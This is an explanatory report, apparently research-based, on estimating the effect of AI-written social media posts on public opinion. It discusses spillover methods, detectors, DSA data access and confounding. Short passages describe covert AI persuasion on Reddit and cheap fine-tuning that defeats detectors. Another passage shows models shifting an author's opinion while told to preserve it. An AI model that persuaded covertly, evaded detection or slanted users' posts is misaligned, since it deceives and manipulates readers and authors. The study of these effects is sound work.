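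The bot used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It had access to the correct answer on whether the statement was true and drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles. It tailored each message to the participant's predicted preferences for news sources and styles of argument. The treatment replaced a fellow participant's opinion with a tailored, well-informed message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of better information.

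Participants with the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, and those without it moved 0.10 points (p < 0.0001). These figures follow the paper's text; one of its tables swaps the treatment and control labels, which would contradict the paper's other results. The difference of 0.25 points is about half a standard deviation of the individual shifts. This difference doesn't measure how far beliefs spread from person to person, because each treated participant had their own bot.

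Of the participants who had the bot, 70.2% followed it at least once. They had to choose three of six entries in each of three rounds, so someone choosing at random would have had an 87.5% chance of following it at least once. Of those who ever followed the bot, 54.4% did so in all three rounds. They made up 38% of the whole treatment group, compared with the 12.5% that random choices would produce. Another 30% never followed it, also more than the 12.5% that random choices would produce. The bot seems to have divided people into those who followed it consistently and those who avoided it. On average, between 49% and 60% followed it per round, so it may have been little more popular than the 50% expected by chance.

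The researchers also scored the accounts that participants followed by the accuracy of their beliefs, from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate). They left out the most accurate account each participant followed in a round, which was the bot if the participant had chosen it. The remaining accounts averaged 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group (p < 0.0001). The researchers conclude that the bot led people to seek out others with accurate beliefs.

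This conclusion is less secure than the result on beliefs. If the people participants could choose had already updated their ratings, those offered to the treatment group were already more accurate. The scoring rule also favours the treatment group. Suppose participants choose from people who score 1, 2 and 3. For a control participant who chose all three, the rule drops the best score, 1, leaving an average of 2.5. For a participant who chose the bot and two of these people at random, it drops only the bot, leaving an expected average of 2. This artificial gap of 0.5 arises only in rounds where a participant followed the bot, but in this example it would still account for about 0.25 to 0.3 of the measured difference of 0.46.

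If the posts change whom people follow, even slightly, that change is an effect of the treatment, so researchers have to use follow lists from before the lottery, as they do with impression counts. The estimate then includes any effect the posts had by changing what people later saw, but the old lists describe actual exposure less accurately each week.

### Contacts that no platform records

Even a perfect log of impressions would leave out what users hear on other apps, in group chats and over dinner. In the Facebook turnout experiment, the online connection between close friends may have mattered partly because it indicated that they also knew each other offline.

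In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) explain that an exposure mapping can use the wrong rule for how contacts influence a person or the wrong set of contacts. On the second problem, they cite work by Egami and by Weinstein and Nevo on unobserved and misspecified networks.

How much a wrong contact list matters depends on how beliefs spread. If hearing the argument once moves a reader by 10 points, missing contacts can hide nearly the whole effect, because a reader whose recorded contacts all stayed silent counts as unexposed but may have heard the argument from someone not on the list. The table shows the average gap researchers would find between exposed and unexposed readers when a separate coin flip or weighted draw decides each contact's treatment.

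| Unrecorded contacts per reader | Half of contacts publish | A tenth of contacts publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.9 |

Treating fewer accounts helps in this case, because the unexposed readers are then less likely to hear the argument from someone else.

If the effects of a reader's contacts add up, it is safer for researchers to include a doubtful contact on their list than to leave out a real one. Suppose each reader has ten contacts who matter, and each of them adds 0.6 points by publishing an AI-written post, for a total spillover effect of 6. If the list contains only five of them, researchers correctly estimate 0.6 points per contact but multiply by five, so they report 3. If the list contains all ten plus ten people who have no influence, they estimate 0.3 points per contact, multiply by twenty and get the correct total of 6. The false contacts add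 noise, so the study needs about twice as many readers to be equally precise.

Clustering can make up for some missing contacts. If Maya's five unrecorded contacts belong to the same cluster as her five recorded ones, all ten receive the same treatment. Comparing treated and untreated clusters then captures the full 6 points, even though half of the connections are unknown. People mostly talk offline to those who live or work nearby, so an experiment that randomises whole towns may capture conversations that one based on the follow graph misses.

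### What outsiders can get in late 2026

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles for outside researchers: they can't change how a closed platform works, they can't observe what happens on it, and they don't know how its systems produce what they do observe. The second obstacle includes being unable to see records of what people saw. Data from the largest platforms has also become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

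Researchers can learn more about exposure on open networks such as Bluesky. If they run their own feed there, they can in principle record which posts they send to each subscriber, but not which ones the subscriber scrolls far enough to see.

Users can also donate data. Some install an extension that records their feeds, as participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. Others request their data from the platform and pass it on. That data may include their likes and comments but not what appeared on their screens. Donors are volunteers, so they may differ from other users. A donation also doesn't show what other people saw, so researchers studying spillover need donations from people who are connected to one another.

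In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those that reach about 45 million people in the EU each month, to give researchers access to data. It wouldn't cover the small local platform in the congestion-charge example. It now covers Reddit, where the Zurich researchers ran their covert experiment, because the EU added Reddit to the list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

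Article 40 has one procedure for publicly accessible data and another for internal data, which would include records of impressions. Researchers must be "vetted" to get internal data. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions, which include belonging to a research institution, studying systemic risks in the EU, and publishing the results free of charge. Systemic risks include harm to public debate and elections, so a study of AI-run influence campaigns could qualify. Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles requests to companies based in Ireland.

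By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for data but had not yet obtained any, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), one team describes requesting data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, it hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

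A successful applicant may still not get records for individual users. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the law never defines "data", and platforms tend to interpret it as predefined sets of anonymised totals. A total might show that 300 people saw a post, but researchers need to know which 300 to construct an exposure mapping.

Researchers' access to public data is also disputed. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, about €40 million of it for restricting researchers' access, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public posts automatically and that its official procedure created further obstacles. X appealed against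 the fine but drew up a plan to improve access, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

Meta settled a different part of its own case on 30 November 2026 by promising to make it easier to report illegal content. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission is still investigating whether Meta gives outsiders an effective tool for monitoring public debate and elections in real time.

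Article 40 covers access to data, so it doesn't oblige a platform to run an experiment or ask its users what they believe. Researchers could run their own lottery among willing accounts, survey the readers, and request the impression records, but they would need all three to succeed at about the same time.

### Estimating spillover from a gradual rollout

Some methods don't require data on the network. In a staggered rollout, researchers treat a growing share of people and measure outcomes at each stage. Causal message passing uses these measurements to estimate how average outcomes change from one stage to the next, then predicts what they would be if everyone or no one were treated.

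The simple model used earlier, with d for the effect of a person's own feed and r for the influence of contacts, shows how this can work. Suppose contacts take a week to have their influence:

average shift this week = d × share treated this week + r × average shift last week

Researchers treat nobody in the first week, then 20%, 40% and 80% of readers, chosen at random. If d is 1.5 and r is 0.5, the averages change as follows.

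| Week | Share treated | Effect of own feeds | Passed on by contacts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.375 | 1.575 |

Researchers see only the second and last columns. In the second week nobody has passed anything on yet, so 0.30 = d × 0.2 and d is 1.5. In the third week readers' own feeds account for 0.60 of the 0.75, and the remaining 0.15 is half of the previous week's shift, so r is 0.5. Researchers can check both values against the fourth week. The effect of treating everybody permanently is then d / (1 − r), or 3 points, and calculating it doesn't require knowing who talks to whom. Comparing treated with untreated readers would have given 1.5 in every week.

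The full method uses the whole distribution of outcomes and allows more complicated rules. Shirani and Bayati explain that randomisation makes the method possible because each treated person activates their own hidden connections, so a random sample of people also provides a sample of the connections.

To work without network data, researchers have to assume that people respond and influence each other in stable ways. Shirani and Bayati assume that everyone with the same characteristics and exposure responds by the same rule, and that people influence each other in the same way however many are treated. They give the example of a behaviour that spreads only after a critical mass of people adopt it, which violates the second assumption. A ranking system that starts to promote a topic once enough people click on it could also violate it, as could readers who change whom they follow because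 of the posts.

The original version of the method also assumes a dense network with many weak connections, whereas social platforms have accounts with huge audiences. Shirani and Bayati suggest tracking the treatment of each of these influencers separately and summarising everyone else with an average. Researchers then need to know who the influencers are, but not who follows them.

Background trends are a more serious problem for studies of belief. Suppose news coverage raises support for the charge by an extra 0.1 points each week. The four averages become 0, 0.4, 0.95 and 1.875. Researchers who know from comparing treated and untreated readers that d is 1.5, but ignore the news, would estimate r at about 0.74. They would then predict a total effect of 5.7 points instead of 3. They could add a term for the trend, but would have to estimate it from the same four averages.

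Shirani and Bayati found this kind of error in a simulated election with 20,000 users. The simulation ran for 40 days and treated 0%, 20%, 40% and 80% of users in successive ten-day blocks. Users became more likely to vote as election day approached, whatever message they received. The method did well for a strong message that showed users what their friends were doing, but it overestimated the effect of a weaker message with only facts about voting. AI-written posts that shift average beliefs by less than a point may resemble the weaker message.

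Small effects also require large surveys. In the example, contacts pass on 0.15 points in the third week. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, estimating one week's average with a standard error of even 0.1 points takes 62,500 answers, unless earlier answers from the same people are used to reduce the noise.

A simpler way to use staggered rollouts is to ignore how beliefs spread over time and extend a straight line to 100% treated, as with saturation levels. This works if influences add up and beliefs have time to settle at each stage. But if hearing a message once produces the full 10-point shift and everybody has ten contacts, treating 20% of people produces an average shift of 9.1 points. A straight line through the results at 0% and 20% would then predict a shift of 46 points at 100%. This method replaces the assumed list of contacts with an assumption about the shape of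 the curve.

### A test on real experiments

The best test of causal message passing on real data is *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026). It reanalyses two experiments on a service marketplace, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants on the treated side, such as drivers in a ride-sharing service. These participants affect one another because they serve the same customers. The paper compares causal message passing, which uses only the outcomes over time, with a network-aware method that uses the record of who served whom, and with a basic method that ignores interference.

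The table shows the direction of each estimated effect on three outcomes, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant at the 5% level. The third outcome was the main one for deciding whether to launch the change.

| Experiment and outcome | Basic method | Network-aware method | Causal message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | Positive* | Negative | Negative* |
| A, second | Positive | Negative | Negative* |
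| A, third | Negative | Positive* | Positive* |
| B, first | Positive | Positive | Positive* |
| B, second | Positive* | Positive | Positive |
| B, third | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The two methods that allow for interference agreed on the direction of the effect in all six cases, while the basic method disagreed with them in four. This is encouraging, but the three outcomes in each experiment are probably related, so the six agreements are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The two methods agreed on statistical significance in only three cases. In the other three, only causal message passing found a significant effect. It may be more sensitive than the network-aware method, or it may understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

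Tan and colleagues withheld effect sizes for confidentiality, so the table doesn't show whether one method found a much larger effect than the other. They also say that neither method reveals the true effect. Five of the six network-aware estimates were not significant, so they are an uncertain standard to test against.

Marketplaces are also easier to study than beliefs. A marketplace records outcomes automatically in every period, while researchers studying beliefs would have to survey people at every stage. They would also have to control from the start who sees AI-written posts, which they can't do if strangers are already publishing such posts without disclosing that AI wrote them.

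## What if nobody knows which posts an AI wrote?

From a complete record of impressions, researchers might learn that Maya saw 50 posts about the congestion charge last week, but not which of them a language model wrote. They need both to calculate her exposure. If they run a lottery among accounts, they know which posts are AI-written because they arranged it. On an ordinary platform, users decide for themselves whether to use a model and rarely mention it, so researchers have to infer the treatment from the text.

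Readers can't reliably identify AI-written posts. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, asked 250 people to judge whether short posts came from a human or an AI. Participants were right 61% of the time when the AI was GPT-4o and 54% when it was a version of GPT-4o with extra training on real tweets, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore rely on detectors, software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it.

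### How many posts do detectors flag?

The two largest recent counts come from GPTZero and Pangram, companies that sell detectors and offer browser extensions that check posts as the user scrolls. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million posts and reviews that users of GPTZero's extension scanned between February and October 2026. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers about a million posts and replies of more than 50 words that users of Pangram's extension scanned between late April and early July. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

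| Platform | Cui, July to October | Spero, April to July |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | about 26% |
| Facebook | 25% | not covered |
| X | 13% | 10% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | about 5% | not covered |

The 26% follows from Spero's statement that LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned items but 62% of the AI-written ones. Pangram flagged over 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. On Reddit, it flagged 11.6% of top-level posts but hardly any replies.

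People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds. The trend is also uncertain because the platforms covered changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that GPTZero's overall figure rose from about 10% in February, across three platforms, to 19% in July, across five. Since then the overall figure has stayed at 18% to 19%.

Both companies also count each post once, however many people see it. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts by how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited them. An author's higher-scoring posts got more reactions and comments than their lower-scoring ones, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. If LinkedIn shows popular posts to more people, AI-written posts may make up a larger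 share of what people see than of what is posted.

For a study of the congestion charge, the AI-written share of political posts matters more than the platform's average. The LinkedIn users who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least. On Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found that between 2022 and 2024 the monthly AI-written share of comments never rose above 1.28% in the main politics forum, but reached 8.46% in a forum for teenagers. The study counted only long comments that its detector flagged with high confidence, so it probably missed many. Much of the AI-written text came from a small fraction of users, so some readers may see a lot of it and others almost none.

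### Why short posts are hard to classify

Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) and flag a text as AI-written if its average score is above a cut-off. An average over a few tokens varies more by chance than an average over hundreds, so short human-written posts are wrongly flagged more often. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate that a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at one length will flag 12.2% of human texts a quarter as long, assuming the average score for human writing doesn't change with length.

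Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars, a free detector, with a cut-off meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages as AI-written. It flagged 16.7% of human passages of 50 tokens and 29.4% of those of 10 tokens. When they chose a separate cut-off for each length to hold false flags at about 5%, the detector caught 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens, but only 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. Fifty tokens is roughly 40 words, about as long as the charity appeals that GPT-4.5 wrote for Caffier and colleagues.

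Commercial detectors do much better, at least on long texts. Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and missed at most 1% of AI passages generated from a simple prompt. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10% and 11%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, reports that Pangram's error rates rise only slightly on short passages. But Pangram's extension doesn't scan posts of 50 words or fewer, and Wu and colleagues also excluded them because they contain too little text for a detector. Readers can therefore infer little about one-sentence posts from the published shares.

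Campaigns can also make their AI-written posts harder to detect. Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on posts about 11 controversial topics, half of them written by humans. GPTZero classified 94.5% correctly when the other half came from ordinary GPT-4o. After they trained GPT-4o further on as few as 800 tweets, GPTZero was right only half the time, so it flagged human and AI-written posts about equally often. Detectors have improved since that test, but the training cost only between 3 cents and $26 for each model tested, which a campaign that wants to hide its use of AI can easily afford.

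### What the errors do to an estimate

Suppose 1,000 readers each see one post about the congestion charge, and 100 of those posts are AI-written. Readers of AI-written posts end up 2 points more supportive than readers of human-written posts. Researchers don't know who wrote each post, so they use a detector that catches 80% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
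|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 |

Only 64% of the flagged posts are AI-written, and so are 2.3% of the others. If the errors are unrelated to what readers believe, the measured difference between the two groups is

2 × (0.64 − 0.023) = 1.2 points

With the error rates of Binoculars at 50 tokens, it would be about 0.5 points. Most of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

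Researchers who know the detector's error rates can reverse the calculation. They can also work out the true share of AI-written posts. In this example, the detector flags 12.5% of all posts, and (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the correct 10%. Researchers can measure the false-flag rate, 5% here, by running the detector on text from before capable models existed, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does with web pages from before 2022. The 80% detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on which models people used and how they used them.

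The errors matter more when each reader sees many posts. If all 50 posts Maya saw were human-written, the detector would still have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of flagging at least one. The exposure "saw any AI-written post" would then be nearly meaningless, because almost everyone would appear to have it. Even Epoch AI's result of no false flags in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-flag rate of about 0.6%, which would give Maya a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

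Counting flags separates exposed from unexposed readers far better than checking for any flag does. A reader of 50 human-written posts gets 2.5 flags on average, and a reader of 45 human-written and 5 AI-written posts gets 6.25. The count still contains errors, which shrink the estimated effect of each post.

Detection errors that are unrelated to belief make effects look smaller. In practice, the errors may be related to belief, because detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others. On 50-token passages, a simple detector that Janga and Zhan tested wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages as AI-written, but only 0.8% of news passages. They also cite evidence that several detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language.

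Suppose half of the human-written posts are formal and half are casual, and that readers of formal posts average 60 while readers of casual ones average 50. The detector still flags 5% of human posts overall, but 9% of one kind and 1% of the other. If the 9% rate applies to formal posts, the measured difference is 2.9 points instead of the true 2. If it applies to casual posts, the measured difference is −0.4, and AI-written posts appear slightly less persuasive than human ones. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error.

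Missed posts can cause a similar problem. If the campaigns that hide most carefully are also the most persuasive, the detector will mostly flag the less persuasive posts and leave the more persuasive ones in the unflagged group.

### Posts that a person wrote and a model edited

Many posts are written partly by a person and partly by an AI. Maya might write a draft, ask a model to improve it, and change a few words back. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but researchers differ in how they count it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) counts mixed posts as AI-written, while Epoch AI counts only a clean "AI" verdict as a detection. Among X's long-form articles, Pangram judged 23.9% to be fully AI-written and another 22.9% to be mixed, so the AI share is about a quarter or nearly half, depending on whether mixed articles count.

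Wu and colleagues avoid the choice by using a score from 0 to 1, but a score doesn't define a treatment. Two posts can both score 0.5 even though a model corrected the grammar throughout one and added a new argument to the other. The no-interference assumption usually comes with the assumption that the treatment has only one version, and "AI-edited" covers many. A platform could define the treatment more precisely by giving a random half of its users an "improve my post" button. It would then estimate the effect of offering the button, whatever people did with it.

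The natural comparison for an AI-written post is often no post, but for an AI-edited post it is the author's own draft. The effect of AI editing on readers therefore depends on what the editing changed.

### How editing can shift an opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models change the opinion in a post while improving its style. They gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models turned a sentence from an argument into a social media post in one task and improved an existing tweet in the other. The researchers instructed them to preserve the author's voice and meaning.

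Tsirtsis and colleagues trained software to score the opinion in a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to human texts with known positions. They compared each post's score before and after editing, using equal numbers of posts for and against where they had enough. They left edits that switched sides out of the main analysis because an author would be unlikely to publish them, but including them gave similar results.

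When Gemma 3, an open model from Google, improved tweets, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly did the same, although some shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. The answers the models gave when asked directly about each topic explain part of this. Models whose answers showed more support for a position also tended to push posts further towards it, with a correlation of 0.41. Atheism was an exception, because the models' answers about it were positive but their edits moved posts against it.

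Only software judged the posts, so it may have mistaken an upbeat tone for support. Gemma made tweets about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favourable, which looks more like general positivity than politics. But tone can't be the whole explanation, because the shifts changed as expected when Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to take an ideological viewpoint. A more conservative viewpoint weakened the shift in favour of abortion and eventually reversed it.

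The results so far are measured, but the effect of edited posts on public opinion is modeled. The model adapts the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how opinions spread, so that contacts see an edited version of each opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower connections. They based the size of each edit on Gemma's actual edits, but chose the users' opinions, their stubbornness and the share of users who let the AI edit everything.

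When 60% of users adopted the AI, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's edits. The shift was up to 8.9 times as large as a single round of editing would cause. It was largest when users weren't stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the edits favoured the smaller side.

The amplification of 8.9 is the top of a range and depends heavily on how firmly people stick to their initial opinions. In the simpler version of the model, where the AI edits everyone's posts, amplification that strong is possible only if people give their initial opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less. Nobody has measured that weight for users of X or LinkedIn. The simulation shows that small edits could add up across a network, but it had no human readers, so it can't show whether the edits change anyone's beliefs.

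Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using X's published instructions, and had another AI model classify Grok's 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the share of supportive claims was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts (95% interval 9 to 38).

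Most of the gap came from a single instruction telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was not statistically significant. A platform can therefore change the slant of text that many users read by editing one sentence, and researchers who examine only posts would miss this. The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so the results may differ for current debates.

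### When some of the accounts are AI

AI-run accounts can also be among the subjects of an experiment. If the outcome is likes or posts, the platform records theirs along with everyone else's. A survey may not exclude them either, because a language model can fill in a questionnaire.

Suppose a platform shows more posts in favour of the congestion charge, and this raises humans' expressed support by 5 points. If a fifth of the accounts are bots that never change their position, the average effect across all accounts is 4 points. If the bots belong to an opposing campaign and react by arguing harder, their expressed support might fall by 4 points, and the average effect would be 3.2 points. With equal numbers of humans and bots, it would be only 0.5 points, although the effect on humans would still be 5.

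In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) propose a way to recover the effect on humans without identifying a single bot. Researchers need only a probability that each account is human, for example from a classifier. They sort accounts into groups with different average probabilities and compare the groups' responses:

| Expected share of humans | Average effect |
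|---|---|
| 20% | −2.2 |
| 80% | 3.2 |

The effect rises by 5.4 points as the human share rises by 60 percentage points. At that rate, an increase in the human share from 80% to 100% adds 1.8 points to the 3.2, so the effect on humans is 5 points.

The full method must also account for interference, since humans and bots respond to one another. It uses causal message passing, which estimates spillover from how average outcomes change over time. Overman and colleagues fit one set of equations to all the groups, then predict how humans would respond if everybody were treated and if nobody were.

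This requires several assumptions. The probabilities have to be right on average within each group. If the group that supposedly contains 80% humans really contains 70%, its average effect is 2.3 and the method estimates 3.8 instead of 5. Researchers must assign treatment at random in each period, and the groups must differ in how much treatment they received as well as in their share of humans. Like the original version of causal message passing, the theory also assumes many weak connections. Finally, humans who look like bots must respond much like other humans. They might not if, for example, the classifier rates people who post fifty times a day about local politics as likely bots.

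Overman and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played all 200 users of an imaginary dating forum, half of them "humans" and half "bots". The treatment was a success story about a couple who had met on the forum. The instructions described the humans as optimists motivated by success stories and the bots as cynics who find positive posts naive.

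As intended, the treatment raised human engagement by 0.505 actions per round and lowered the bots' by 0.418, for an average effect of 0.043. Standard methods found an effect near zero. The new method came much closer to the human effect. Its three versions differed in how well the classifier separated humans from bots, and one had an average error of 0.037. The version with the most accurate classifier did worst in the final round, when its estimate was 0.159 too low. Overman and colleagues suggest that this classifier left too little variety between groups.

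The simulation shows that the method can separate two opposite reactions when programmers have built them in. It doesn't show that real bots react this way, or that classifiers give accurate enough probabilities on a real platform. The method also estimates how a change to the platform would affect humans while the bots are still there. To estimate a campaign's effect, researchers would have to compare the platform with bots to one without them.

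### Experiments where the researcher knows the author

Researchers avoid most of these problems when they generate the posts themselves, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. They know which model wrote each post, what instructions it was given, and whether anybody edited the result, so their estimate doesn't depend on a detector.

Researchers who randomly assign AI-written posts still don't know who wrote the rest of the feed. If 13% of the other posts are AI-written, random assignment makes that share about the same in both groups, so the comparison remains fair. But it measures the effect of additional AI-written posts on people who already see some, which may be smaller than the effect of the first ones. If a lottery decides which accounts use AI, some owners in the control group may use it too. If 20% of their posts are AI-written, a true 2-point difference between AI-written and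 human-written posts would appear as 1.6 points.

The human-written posts need checking too, because a writer hired for the comparison may use a chatbot without saying so. Epoch AI and Dawkins and colleagues avoided this problem by using texts from before ChatGPT. No such texts exist for a new topic, such as a congestion charge that a city has just proposed, so researchers may have to watch people write the posts.

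The posts that researchers write may also differ from those that real campaigns publish. Researchers could study the real ones by randomising whose feeds the detector filters, instead of randomising the posts. A browser extension could hide flagged posts from a random half of its users and leave the other half's feeds unchanged. With the error rates in the earlier example, it would hide 80 of every 100 AI-written posts, along with 45 of every 900 human ones. Comparing the two groups would give a fair estimate of how the filter, including its mistakes, affects beliefs. A third group, for whom the extension hid equally many posts at random, would show how much of that effect came from seeing fewer posts.

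## Can the effect of a past campaign be estimated without an experiment?

Researchers can randomise a filter only while a campaign is running, and many covert campaigns come to light after they have ended. By then, researchers can get at most a record of who posted what, who followed whom and, with luck, some users' answers to a survey from the time. Who saw the posts depended on users' interests, their friends and the ranking system's predictions of what they would click on, rather than on chance. All of these are also related to what users would believe without the campaign.

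### What can look like influence

Suppose Tom shares AI-written posts in favour of the congestion charge, and a month later his friend Maya supports it too. He may have persuaded her, or they may have met through a cycling club, and cyclists tend to like the charge. The second explanation is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. They may also have read the same newspaper report on air pollution. Or Maya may have started following Tom because she was already warming to the charge, in which case her change of mind led to the exposure. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), homophily and shared surroundings are problems in nearly every study of this kind.

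*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem by asking whether you would follow a friend off a bridge. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because a shared taste for danger made them friends, or because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey would stop Ian only in the first case, but an observer who sees them both jump can't tell which case it is.

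They prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both friendships and behaviour, data on who did what and when can't separate influence from homophily without strong extra assumptions. Tom's past opinion is a clue to his traits. Because he and Maya are friends, his traits are a clue to hers, and her traits affect what she will think next month. Tom's past opinion therefore predicts Maya's future one even if he has never influenced her. Adjusting for Maya's own past opinion doesn't solve this in general, because the trait can keep affecting her opinion afterwards.

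A popular test based on one-way friendships can find signs of influence where there is none. If Maya names Tom as a friend but Tom doesn't name her, he should influence her more than she influences him, whereas a shared newspaper should affect both equally. The test therefore takes a stronger link in one direction to suggest influence. Shalizi and Thomas found such a difference in a simulated network where nobody influences anybody. It can arise when people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

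The false effect can be large. Suppose half of 1,000 readers cycle to work and half drive. Cyclists average 70 on support for the charge, drivers average 40, and a campaign's posts change nobody's mind. If 80% of cyclists and 20% of drivers saw the posts, the readers who saw them average 64 and the others 46. This gap of 18 points disappears when researchers compare cyclists with cyclists and drivers with drivers. But if they have to guess from people's posts who cycles, and are right 80% of the time, a gap of 13 points remains.

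### What researchers have to assume

Adjustment works if the researchers have recorded everything that affects both exposure and belief. Statisticians call this assumption "no unmeasured confounding" or conditional ignorability. Liu, Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Auto-Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects on a Network*, write the network version as

A ⊥ Y(a) | L, for every possible list of treatments a

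A is the list of everybody's actual treatments, Y(a) is the list of beliefs people would hold under treatments a, and L contains everybody's recorded characteristics. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once researchers know L, knowing who received the posts must not help them predict what anybody would have believed under any assignment. Maya's own characteristics aren't enough, because Tom's habits may affect both what reaches her and what she thinks.

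A second assumption, positivity, is that every possible list of treatments had some chance of occurring. If a campaign could reach only cyclists, no amount of data would show how it would have affected drivers.

Researchers can use the recorded characteristics in two ways. An outcome model predicts each reader's belief under a given exposure, while an exposure model estimates each reader's chance of that exposure and then weights readers as in a randomised experiment. A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

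estimated mean if exposed = average over all readers of [m + (D/π) × (Y − m)]

Here m is the belief the outcome model predicts a reader would hold if exposed, π is the estimated chance of exposure, Y is the reader's actual belief, and D is 1 for exposed readers and 0 for the rest. The second term uses the exposed readers to correct the model's mistakes. In the example with cyclists and drivers, the right answer is 55.

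| Predicted belief (m) | Estimated chance of exposure (π) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 70 for cyclists, 40 for drivers | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 55 |
| Wrong: 50 for everyone | Right: 80% for cyclists, 20% for drivers | 55 |
| Wrong: 50 for everyone | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 64 |

The estimate is correct if either model is correct. But if nobody recorded who cycles, both models will be wrong, and the estimate will be 64, the same as in a naive comparison.

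Liu and colleagues extend this estimator to networks. They ask what a reader would believe if the treatments of everyone within a chosen number of steps were set to particular values and everyone further away kept their own. In an experiment, the exposure model is correct by construction because the researchers designed the random assignment. With a past campaign, they have to estimate both models from a single network whose members all affect one another. Liu and colleagues point out that this is impossible without further restrictions, such as a rule for how each person's outcome depends on their neighbours' outcomes. Their margins of error also require that no major hub dominates the network, which is a demanding assumption for a social platform.

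### How well adjustment has worked on Facebook

Researchers can rarely check how much bias remains after adjustment, because they would need an experiment on the same question. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) had such an experiment for *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, which examined how information and media spread between Facebook users. They compared a randomised experiment of 220 million observations with an analysis that replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million non-experimental observations.

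Without adjustment, the observational estimate overstated peer influence by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for earlier behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91% of it, leaving an estimate about 30% too high. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97% of the bias and gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

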